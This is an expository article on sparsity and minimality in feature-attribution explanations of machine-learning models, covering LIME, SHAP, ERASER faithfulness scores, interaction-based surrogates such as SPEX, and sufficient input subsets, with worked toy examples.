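# Sparsity and minimality as criteria for feature-attribution explanations

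## What sparse and minimal mean for an explanation

A feature-attribution explanation divides the credit for a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the features of the input. For a model that scores loan applications, the features might be income, outstanding debt and years at the current address. For an image classifier they are usually pixels, and for a language model they are tokens (words or pieces of words). An explanation can contain thousands of numbers, and researchers generally prefer one that concentrates the credit on a few features. They describe this preference with two terms that have different meanings, sparse and minimal. An explanation is sparse to the extent that its credit goes to few features. It is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from serving its purpose. Both criteria can conflict with faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation reflect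 what the model uses, because a model may use many features.

### Vectors, subsets and baselines

Let f be the model, x an input with d features, and f(x) the number to explain, for instance the probability of the predicted class. Many methods return an attribution vector, which holds one number per feature. Others return only a set S of features, often called a rationale when the input is text. The most common way to turn a vector into a set is to keep the features with the k highest entries, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

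Both forms rely on comparisons with inputs that are missing some features. Few models accept incomplete inputs, so removing a feature normally means replacing it with a baseline value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: zeros, the population average, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the data type, such as a blurred copy of the image. None of these is neutral. An image with most of its pixels set to zero is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may be due more to this than to the loss of those pixels. An alternative is to average the output over the values that the missing features plausibly take, given the features still present. Sarpong and Commey point out that this is equivalent to drawing replacements from the data at large only when the features are statistically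 independent.

Two methods of computing the vector are common. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, switches features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages the change in output from each feature over all possible orders. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradient for each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change in value. With either method, the attributions add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline.

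### A matter of degree and a yes-or-no property

Sparsity depends only on the attribution vector, so it can be measured without running the model. The simplest measure counts the non-zero entries, while the Gini index, a measure of inequality, also takes their sizes into account. When the explanation is a selected subset of the input, sparsity is the share left out, so selecting five words from a hundred gives 95%. Even a vector of random numbers can be made as sparse as desired by setting enough of its entries to zero.

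Minimality depends on the model because a set of features is minimal relative to some requirement, most often that it keep the prediction unchanged. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, call a set sufficient if fixing its features keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take within an allowed range. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient, and cardinality-minimal if no other sufficient set has fewer features.

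A subset-minimal explanation can be larger than a cardinality-minimal one. Take the rule "x1 OR (x2 AND x3)", where all three features equal 1 and can switch to 0. Feature 1 alone is sufficient, and cardinality-minimal. Features 2 and 3 together are also sufficient, and neither can be removed, so the pair is subset-minimal but twice the size. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) makes the same distinction between an explanation with no redundant features and one of minimum size. A similar ambiguity occurs inside neural networks, where several different subnetworks can implement the same behaviour (*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

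A minimal set can be large. If a model has a hundred switches as inputs and outputs 1 only when all of them are on, the only minimal sufficient subset for that output contains all hundred, so the subset's sparsity is zero.

### Faithfulness and two scores for it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The distinction matters especially for short explanations, because a list of three sensible features is easy to believe whether or not the model relied on them. Jacovi and Goldberg find no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. They also argue for treating it as a matter of degree, because any explanation approximates the model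 and so loses information.

The two scores that recur most often come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of text-classification tasks in which human annotators had marked the supporting evidence. Write x_S for the input with only the features in S kept, and x_−S for the input with the features in S removed. Then:

sufficiency score = f(x) − f(x_S)

comprehensiveness score = f(x) − f(x_−S)

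Here f is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted on the full input. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected features alone nearly reproduce the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness should be high, meaning that confidence drops sharply when those features are removed.

DeYoung and colleagues scored an attribution vector by keeping its top-ranked tokens. They kept either as many tokens as the human-marked evidence contained on average, or the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, averaging the results. With the second method, ranking tokens in movie reviews by the model's gradients gave a comprehensiveness score of 0.142 and a sufficiency score of 0.112, while a random ranking gave 0.058 and 0.330. Both measures are still used for language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them at the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

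DeYoung and colleagues said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question, and a later result supports their caution. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure for gaming both scores. On a dataset of clinical-trial articles, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen tokens from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. A good score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness when whoever supplies the explanation could have optimised for it.

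### One small model, several answers

Suppose f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), the input is (1,1,1), and the baseline is 0 for every feature. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there is one unit of credit to divide.

The Shapley values average each feature's effect over the six orders in which the features can switch on. Feature 1 changes the output from 0 to 1 whenever it does not come first, which happens in four orders. Feature 2 does so only in the order 1, 2, 3, and feature 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2. The attribution vector is therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Integrated Gradients needs a smooth function, and the natural choice is x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3). At a fraction a of the way along the line, the gradient for feature 1 is 2a − a², which integrates to 2/3, and the other two features again get 1/6 each.

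The table below gives the two scores. Feature 3 behaves exactly like feature 2, so the table omits any set that differs from a listed one only by swapping the two features.

| Set S | Output with only S kept | Output with S removed | Sufficiency score (low is good) | Comprehensiveness score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
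| {2,3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of features that matter depends on the test. Three features have non-zero attributions. Only two are needed to keep the prediction, since the minimal sufficient subsets are {1,2} and {1,3}, and nothing in the model favours one subset over the other. Only one is needed to break the prediction, because removing feature 1 alone flips the output. Cutting the attribution vector down to its top entry gives the sparsest possible explanation, with the best possible comprehensiveness score and the worst possible sufficiency score.

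The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is (0,0,1) instead of (0,0,0), feature 3 is on by default, feature 1 alone is sufficient, and the Shapley values become (1, 0, 0). The explanation shrinks from three features to one, although the model and the input are unchanged.

### Why a faithful explanation may be long

The whole input, in the last row of the table, is perfect on both scores. As Bassan and colleagues observe, it is always sufficient, because keeping every feature doesn't change the prediction. Neither formula penalizes size, so brevity has to be a separate requirement.

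How much that demand costs depends on the model. In the AND/OR case, going from three features to two costs nothing on either score. Now take a model that averages a hundred features, all equal to 1, against a baseline of 0. The honest attribution is 1/100 for each. An explanation that keeps only ten features has a sufficiency score of 0.9 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.1, and no cleverer choice of ten would improve on that. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, had this kind of case in mind when they wrote that an explanation with equal weight on every feature may be faithful and still too complex for its user. (Their own faithfulness measure handles it badly. It correlates the summed attributions of equal-sized groups of features with the change in output on removing each group, and if all the attributions are equal those sums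 never vary, so the correlation is undefined.)

### The same words for different quantities

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas for such properties. They found that papers use the same term for different quantities, and also give the same quantity different names. Sarpong and Commey, for example, use "sensitivity" for a desirable property, the requirement that a feature which changes the prediction receive a non-zero attribution. Bhatt and colleagues use the word for an explanation's tendency to shift when the input barely changes, which they consider a defect.

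Small changes in a formula can also reverse how an explanation is rated. DeYoung and colleagues allow negative sufficiency scores, which occur when the model is more confident on the extract than on the full text, and treat them as excellent. The workshop version of *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, by Chen, Subhash and colleagues, takes the absolute value, so a rise in confidence counts against the explanation as much as an equal fall.

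"Nothing can be dropped" can mean that no single feature can be removed from the explanation, or that no smaller subset of its features would suffice. These conditions are equivalent when the features outside the explanation may take any allowed value, but they can differ when those features are set to a fixed baseline. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when two switches agree and 0 otherwise, the input is (1,1), and the baseline is 0. Resetting either switch alone changes the output to 0, but resetting both leaves it at 1, so the pair meets only the first condition.

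Shanklin and colleagues proved more generally that any two of three faithfulness criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The criteria are the sufficiency score, the comprehensiveness score and infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the output change that an attribution vector predicts and the actual change. The researchers think the choice among these criteria needs to be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

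### Reasons for wanting short explanations

The most common reason for wanting sparse explanations is that people have limited attention. Bhatt and colleagues start from the premise that people cannot process much information at once. Subhash and colleagues define compactness as the cognitive effort an explanation demands, though they concede that the versions that can be computed essentially measure size. Whether people do better with fewer features is an empirical question, and not everyone wants a short explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who may not have time for a complicated explanation, with a scientist studying protein interactions, who would rather rule out false leads from a long list than miss a real one.

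Everyday explanation gives another reason. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and cognitive biases influence their choice. They also tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) likewise ties the quality of an explanation to the listener's interests and background knowledge. This work supports selecting causes more than it supports minimizing their number. In the AND/OR model, {1,2} and {1,3} are equally short, and a person choosing between them would want to know what the listener already takes for granted, which counting features doesn't measure.

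Bhatt and colleagues cite a philosophy of science paper, Batterman and Rice's *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), to support explanations that contain only relevant and representative features. The citation fits only loosely, because Batterman and Rice were writing about highly simplified models that account for patterns across very different systems, and they denied that such models explain by sharing features with real systems. They held that the explanation comes from showing why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant. Lange, in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), objected that this account risks becoming a version of the common-features view, which would bring it closer to the use that Bhatt and colleagues make of it. The demonstration of irrelevance carries over most naturally to feature attribution, where a sufficiency test provides one by varying the features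 left out of the explanation and checking whether the output stays the same.

That test also gives short explanations an advantage unrelated to attention. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) argue in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* that when fixing a few features keeps the prediction steady, the explanation is broad as well as simple, because it covers every input that shares those features. In the AND/OR model, fixing features 1 and 2 covers two of the eight possible inputs, while fixing all three covers only one.

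Sometimes the format of an explanation determines how many features it lists. In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan application must send the applicant a notice listing the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the law as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons. It fixes the length of the notice before anyone has looked at how many features the model used, then compares notices of that length by the average Shapley-type contribution of the features listed.

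## LIME: limiting an explanation to a fixed number of features

The loan notice is a case where someone decides the length of the explanation before looking at the model. The best-known attribution method that works this way is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To allow for people's limited attention, the user of LIME picks a number K, and the explanation contains at most K features. (Learned selectors such as L2X also fix the number, but train a network to make the selection.)

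### The objective and the algorithm

LIME fits a simple model g, the surrogate, to the behaviour of f around the input x. The surrogate's inputs are masks, rows of ones and zeros that record which parts of x are present. For text the parts are words. For images they are patches of similar pixels, and a zero turns the patch grey. LIME looks for the surrogate that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term is the local error, L = Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where z is a masked copy of the input and z′ is its mask. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, so copies close to the original count most. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates and set Ω to zero if at most K weights are non-zero and to infinity otherwise, so no gain in accuracy can justify using more than K features.

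The algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate N masks. For each one, draw at random how many parts to keep, then which.
2. Run f on each masked copy and weight the result by π.
3. Choose K features with the Lasso, a linear regression that adds λΣ|w| to the squared error and so sets many weights w to exactly zero. The search lowers λ from a value at which every weight is zero until K features have entered.
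4. Fit an ordinary weighted regression on those K features. Its weights are the explanation.

The third step is an approximation, because finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing subsets, and a text of 100 words has about 17 trillion ten-word subsets. The fourth step is needed because the Lasso's penalty also shrinks the weights of the features it keeps.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, or could vary from one prediction to the next, but they kept it constant. None of the four steps adjusts K to the number of features the model uses.

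### A test on models with known features

Their main test of faithfulness used sparse logistic regressions and decision trees trained to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each dataset. They limited both types of model to at most ten features on any review, so they knew which features were truly important for every prediction. They then ran LIME with K = 10 and 15,000 masks and measured recall, the share of those features that appeared in the explanation. Average recall was above 90% for both types of model on both datasets. A greedy procedure that removed the most influential words one by one did badly on the trees, where changing a single feature often has no effect.

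This is good evidence that masking plus the Lasso can find a few relevant words among thousands of candidates, but weaker evidence of faithfulness. Recall doesn't measure the sizes of the weights or penalize irrelevant words. If a tree used four words, a list of ten could include six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The test also can't show how much a limit of ten reduces faithfulness when the model uses two hundred words, which is when the limit matters.

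A second experiment comes closer to that case because it included models without the ten-feature restriction, such as a random forest trained on word embeddings. The researchers labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and a simulated user judged from the LIME explanation alone, again with K = 10, whether removing them would change the prediction. The F1 scores ranged from 91.8 to 96.7, compared with 81.7 to 94.3 for gradient-based explanations. Ten features were thus usually enough to tell whether a prediction would change, although that is a much coarser question than how far the output would move.

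Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They proposed estimating how well the surrogate fits f on the sampled masks and showing the user this estimate.

### Attributions that must add up

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) started instead from the requirement that attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output, which they call local accuracy. Their SHAP values are Shapley values measured from that average rather than from a fixed baseline. Lundberg and Lee also require that a missing feature gets zero attribution, and that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Only one attribution vector meets all three conditions. Sarpong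 and Commey stress that this vector is unique only after someone has decided how to compute the output with features missing.

Lundberg and Lee also showed how to obtain these values from LIME's own objective. The weights π must take a particular form, infinite for the full and the empty mask, which forces the surrogate to match f exactly at both. Ω(g) must also be zero, so a cap on length is incompatible with the guarantee. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. SHAP values can still be sparse if the model ignores most features, whereas LIME's limit K depends on the reader. In one experiment, on a decision tree that used 3 of 100 features, Lundberg and Lee estimated the SHAP values with a version of the Lasso because it needed fewer runs of the model.

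The AND/OR model from the previous section, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) with baseline 0, shows what K = 1 discards. The table compares five linear surrogates by their R², the share of the variation in f across all eight masks that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(g − f)² / Σ(f − average f)²

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The least-squares rows weight all masks equally, unlike LIME.

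| Surrogate | Weights | Constant | Prediction at the input (true value 1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Shapley values, top entry only | 2/3, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| One feature, forced to add up | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| One feature, least squares | 3/4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Three features, least squares | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | −1/4 | 1 | 0.73 |

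Keeping only the top entry of the Shapley vector leaves a third of the credit unaccounted for. Requiring the single weight to equal the total fixes the sum, but the explanation is then the same as for a model that depends only on feature 1. The least-squares version predicts 0.75 whenever feature 1 is on, even when the other two are off and the true output is 0. None of the three one-feature versions shows that feature 2 or feature 3 must also be present.

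When a model has more features, the credit for those the surrogate omits can end up in its constant. For the model that averages a hundred features, a least-squares surrogate restricted to ten of them gives each a weight of 0.01. Its constant is 0.45, which is the average combined contribution of the other ninety. A user who sees only the ten weights cannot tell that the constant includes this contribution.

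### Ties and unstable selections

That model also has no best set of ten features, since all 17 trillion sets are equally good, but the Lasso still returns one. Suppose two features have identical columns in the table of masks, meaning they are always present or absent together. Only the sum of their weights affects the fit, and the penalty λΣ|w| is the same however that sum is divided between them, as long as neither weight is negative. The choice between them then depends on how the software is implemented. If the columns are similar but not identical, the feature that correlates slightly better with the output in this sample enters first and accounts for most of what the other would have explained, so the other may never enter. A new sample of masks can reverse which feature enters first.

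Features that are correlated in the training data need not have correlated columns, because LIME masks each one separately. They can still cause ties, because a model trained on near-duplicates may spread its weight over them. Sampling noise then determines which of the similar weights reach the top K. In the AND/OR model with K = 2, chance determines whether feature 2 or feature 3 takes second place. LIME's sampling also adds some correlation, because a mask that keeps one word is more likely to keep others. If every number of kept words is equally likely, any two columns have a correlation of 1/3 before weighting.

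Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weights π. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this by running LIME repeatedly on a single data point and recording how often it selected each feature. The paper identified three sources of uncertainty: sampling variance, the choice of settings (such as sample size), and differences between data points. A fixed K makes the problem more visible to the user because a small change in the weights that barely alters a full attribution vector can replace an entry in a short list.

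### Sparse surrogates for language models

The same method is now used to explain the output of large language models. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find which sentences of a supplied document led a model to generate a given statement. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original statement on the unbounded logit scale, and fits a Lasso. Unlike LIME, it fixes the penalty λ and lets the number of selected sentences depend on the data. It also keeps each sentence independently with probability 1/2, without giving extra weight to masks close to the full text.

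Independent masks keep the columns nearly uncorrelated, so the number of masks the Lasso needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example about Antarctic weather, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the surrogates by correlating the predicted and actual rankings of random deletions. With the models of the time, such as Llama-3-8B, surrogates fitted to 32 masks matched or beat attention, gradients and deleting sentences one at a time. The Lasso with uniform weights also found more influential sentences than the same regression with SHAP's weights. Correlations were lower when the units were words, possibly because a statement depends on many words or words interact more strongly than sentences do.

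Their evidence that few sentences matter is incomplete, however, because they counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. If two sentences state the same fact, both can fail this test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect linear surrogates to be inaccurate when many sources repeat the same information. For example, if any one of five sentences is enough to produce the statement, a least-squares surrogate of the probability gives each a weight of only 1/16 and predicts a probability of 0.81 when all five are deleted, although the true value is 0. As a safeguard, they suggest holding back some masks and checking the surrogate's predictions on them.

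ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not supply. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) instead computes a LIME-style regression on a smaller open model that scores the closed model's text. The method omits the regression's constant and normalizes the weights, so the final scores don't show how much of the output they account for. It also needs evidence that the smaller model's attributions apply to the closed model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that attention patterns converge across model sizes, but that this similarity poorly predicts whether attributions transfer from one model to another.

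### Keeping interactions instead of features

In the last row of the table, a linear surrogate with all three features still misses 27% of the variation. That share comes from interactions, which are effects that depend on several features together, so no choice of K can recover it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score words individually assign positive scores to "never" and "fails" and miss the double negative. SPEX builds its surrogate from a small number of interactions, each with one coefficient in a Fourier expansion of f over the masks. Because an input with n features has 2ⁿ possible interactions, SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose masks that let it locate the large coefficients without listing the rest.

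On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, reproduced the models' outputs up to about 20% better than methods that ignore interactions between features, measured by R² on random masks. It handled inputs of around 1,000 features, whereas earlier interaction methods handled up to about 20. Only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the coefficients were non-zero, but that percentage is so small mostly because n features have 2ⁿ coefficients.

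*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful count. They noticed that when a large interaction is important, the smaller ones inside it usually are too. Decision trees learn such nested patterns well, so they fitted an ensemble of trees to the masked outputs and extracted the coefficients from it. This needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full expansion, and the result was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than the Lasso, whose R² stopped improving as the number of masks grew. SHAP values had an R² below zero, partly because the test used random masks, which keep about half the features, while SHAP's weighting favours masks that keep almost all or almost none.

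A surrogate with two hundred coefficients is a long explanation. The image-captioning inputs in Butler and colleagues' experiments had only 60 to 85 features, so a complete attribution vector would have been shorter than the "sparse" surrogate. Sparsity in this work mainly makes the surrogate feasible to compute. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the model lacks sparse structure, and that reading the interactions by hand is slow.

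The count also depends on how the interactions are written. The AND/OR model has eight non-zero Fourier coefficients, the maximum for three features, but needs only three terms as a sum of ANDs: x1x2 + x1x3 − x1x2x3. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier form because the AND form can greatly amplify noise in the outputs. Several 2026 papers use ANDs and ORs nonetheless. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that such surrogates closely match language models' outputs across masks, with errors concentrated around zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which a few interactions must suffice, including that the network doesn't rely on interactions among very many inputs. It also reports finding a compact set of strong interactions in samples of 20 prompts per model and dataset.

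It is less clear whether people would recognize these interactions as reasons. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that these annotations cannot confirm that SPEX combined the sentences correctly, because the annotators marked which sentences were necessary but not how they combine.

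Butler and colleagues also converted their interactions back into a list of features. For any chosen length r, they searched the surrogate for the r features whose joint removal would change its output most. This takes negligible time because the surrogate has few terms. Removing the features they found changed the language models' outputs over 20% more than removing the features chosen by methods that don't model interactions.

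## Input reduction and sufficient input subsets: the smallest input that keeps the prediction

LIME's user sets the length of the explanation and accepts whatever accuracy follows. Other methods remove as much of the input as they can while keeping the model's prediction, so the length depends on the model. The remaining input is a sufficient subset, though usually only for one fixed baseline. When researchers applied these methods to neural networks, many of the subsets were tiny and meaningless to people. Researchers still disagree about whether this reflects a flaw in the models or in the test.

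### Sufficient and destroying regions

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defined two regions of an image. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. The two can differ greatly in size. In a photograph of several seals, a small patch showing part of one whiskered face kept the classifier over 90% confident, but all the seals had to be covered to destroy the prediction. In the AND/OR model of the first section, by contrast, the destroying set is smaller than the sufficient set.

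Dabkowski and Gal looked for one region that does both jobs. Let M be a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and let Φ(X, M) be the image X with filler wherever M is low. They minimized

L(M) = λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·AV(M) − log f(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃·f(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

TV penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values, and AV, the mask's average value, penalizes its area. The third term rewards confidence when only the selected region remains, and the last penalizes confidence when that region is removed. Optimizing the mask separately for each image took over a hundred steps, so a second network was trained to produce it in one step.

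The smoothness term is needed because a mask can change the prediction without hiding the object. In one example, a barely visible mask stopped a classifier from recognizing a tabby cat. The filler can also distort the prediction, since plain green may count as evidence of grass, and so of animals that often appear with it. Dabkowski and Gal therefore randomly used either a blurred copy of the image or a noisy colour as the filler.

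For evaluation they avoided masks altogether. They cropped the image to the tightest rectangle around the region, resized the crop and ran the classifier on it. The score is

s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the crop's share of the image area and p is the probability of the class. Low is good. Halving the area improves the score by exactly as much as halving the probability worsens it. For a classifier called GoogLeNet, the trained masks averaged 0.318, close to the 0.284 of boxes drawn by people, while gradient maps scored 0.451 and the whole image 1.366. A central box covering half of every image scored 0.645, and nearly all of its advantage over the whole image comes from the area term (log 2 is 0.69). The score also gives no credit for shrinking below 5%, and it treats two pixels in opposite corners as the whole image. It could not have rewarded the scattered pixel sets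 that later work found.

### Deleting the least important word

With text, it is possible to delete words outright. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called their procedure input reduction:

1. Estimate each word's importance, meaning the fall in the probability of the original prediction if that word goes. The gradient gives an approximation for all words at once.
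2. Delete the least important word.
3. Repeat on the shortened text, and stop before the prediction changes.

To get even shorter results, they kept up to five candidates at each step instead of one. They shortened questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset) to an average of 2.3 words, hypotheses to compare with a premise (SNLI) to 1.5, and questions about a picture (VQA) to 2.3, leaving the paragraph, premise and picture unchanged. In one case the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

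Crowd workers, unlike the models, often could not answer correctly from the reduced inputs. On 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly, people's F1 score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the reduced one, and their accuracy on VQA fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. On SNLI, the drop in accuracy ranged from 49 points for entailment pairs to 3 for neutral pairs. Feng and colleagues also showed workers each reduced text beside a version with words deleted at random. Workers preferred the reduced text between 42% and 62% of the time, so they seemed to find it little better than the random version.

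The early deletions are better evidence about the model than the final fragments, because a question with one word missing is still close to ordinary text, while a fragment such as "did" resembles nothing in the training data. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the first word removed was "Broncos". The model's confidence hardly changed, although the paragraph also said where the opposing team practised. This result is hard to attribute to an unusual input.

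### Backward selection with a threshold

Input reduction preserves the predicted label but sets no minimum for confidence. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, added a threshold τ. Their sufficient input subsets must satisfy f(x_S) ≥ τ, with every masked feature set to its average in the data. The search has three stages:

1. Start with all features. Mask the one whose loss leaves f highest, and continue until none is left, recording the order.
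2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore features in reverse order until f reaches τ. The restored features form the subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and search the remaining features for another one. Stop when what remains no longer reaches τ.

The first stage continues even after confidence drops below τ, because confidence sometimes recovers as more features are removed. Carter and colleagues proved that removing any single feature from the resulting subset lowers confidence below τ. With a fixed baseline, this guarantee is weaker than subset-minimality, and methods that guarantee subset-minimality need formal reasoning about the model.

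In the AND/OR model with τ = 1, masking either feature 2 or feature 3 first leaves the output unchanged, so the two tie. If the search masks feature 2 first, it returns {1,3}. It then stops, because feature 2 alone gives an output of 0. It never returns the equally good subset {1,2}, because the subsets may not overlap. Carter and colleagues imposed this restriction to limit computation and keep the collection short.

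*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* tries to recover every minimal set. If adding features never breaks sufficiency, every set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. The method proposes sets in groups and rewards each one for the sufficient sets that contain it but no other proposal in the group. Here {1,2} and {1,3} both earn a reward, while {1,2,3} earns nothing beside either of them. A size penalty would instead favour the smallest set and neglect larger minimal ones. The experiments covered logical formulas, chemical reaction conditions and circuits inside a language model. Applying the method to input features would need some care, because adding features can break sufficiency when the baseline is fixed.

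Sufficient subsets can be meaningful. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets to test networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The sufficient subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than selections based on LIME or Integrated Gradients did. On beer reviews, when those two methods selected as many words as the sufficient subset contained, the prediction often fell far short of the threshold, and they needed many more words to reach it.

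### Pixel sets that people cannot read

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) examined three image-classification networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. With τ at 0.99, the average sufficient subset was 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 scattered pixels. The researchers coined the term overinterpretation for a model classifying an image confidently from regions where people see nothing meaningful. Four volunteers who saw only the top 5% of pixels from 100 images chose the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With half the pixels, they chose correctly 68.2% of the time.

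The networks classified their own 5% subsets with 92.5% to 94.8% accuracy, within half a point of their accuracy on full images. This near-match is largely a result of the search, which picks pixels that preserve the prediction, whether right or wrong. The more informative results are that average confidence was slightly higher on the subsets than on the full images, and that accuracy on a random 5% of pixels was no better than chance.

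Photographs in the ImageNet dataset have too many pixels for the original search, which would need about four billion model runs per image. Carter and colleagues instead used gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time. The Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, these pixels traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

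Some of the pattern came from the search. The subsets for one CIFAR-10 network, ResNet20, clustered along the bottom border, which the researchers attributed to how the software broke ties. When they broke ties at random, the cluster moved towards the centre. The border pixels were still sufficient, but many other pixels would have worked equally well.

### Meaningless cues or unnatural inputs

Carter and colleagues regard such explanations as faithful. If a model relies on meaningless patterns, an accurate method should report them, and a method that returns sensible-looking regions may hide the problem. They also checked whether inflated confidence was responsible. After they recalibrated the networks so that stated confidence matched accuracy more closely, the subsets for the two ResNets grew only to 2.9% and 3.5% of the image. (The third network's grew to 8.3%, but only 23 images still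 reached 99% confidence.)

The opposing view is that the network must output something even for an out-of-distribution image, so a search through enough subsets will find some for which the output happens to match the original prediction. Feng and colleagues lean this way. They compare their reduced texts to "rubbish examples", inputs that belong to no class but still produce high confidence, and trace the problem to training that never teaches a model to be unsure. They blame the model, but they still don't think the reduced text "did" explains the original answer.

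*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) states the objection more carefully. Hooker and colleagues had argued that when accuracy falls on masked inputs, nobody can tell whether the cause is lost information or unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, because the output changed when the features did. Their own objection is that people take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose a model learns to classify single words, and the explanation replaces the word with a mask symbol that never occurred in training. The model's output for that symbol cannot reflect anything it learned about the task, yet every attribution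 depends on that output.

The dispute is partly about what the explanation is meant to show. By construction, a sufficient subset shows what the model would do with those features alone. To be faithful, the explanation must also reflect the model's use of those features when it sees the whole input. Testing the subset with the other features masked supports this only if the model treats partial inputs much as it treats ordinary ones.

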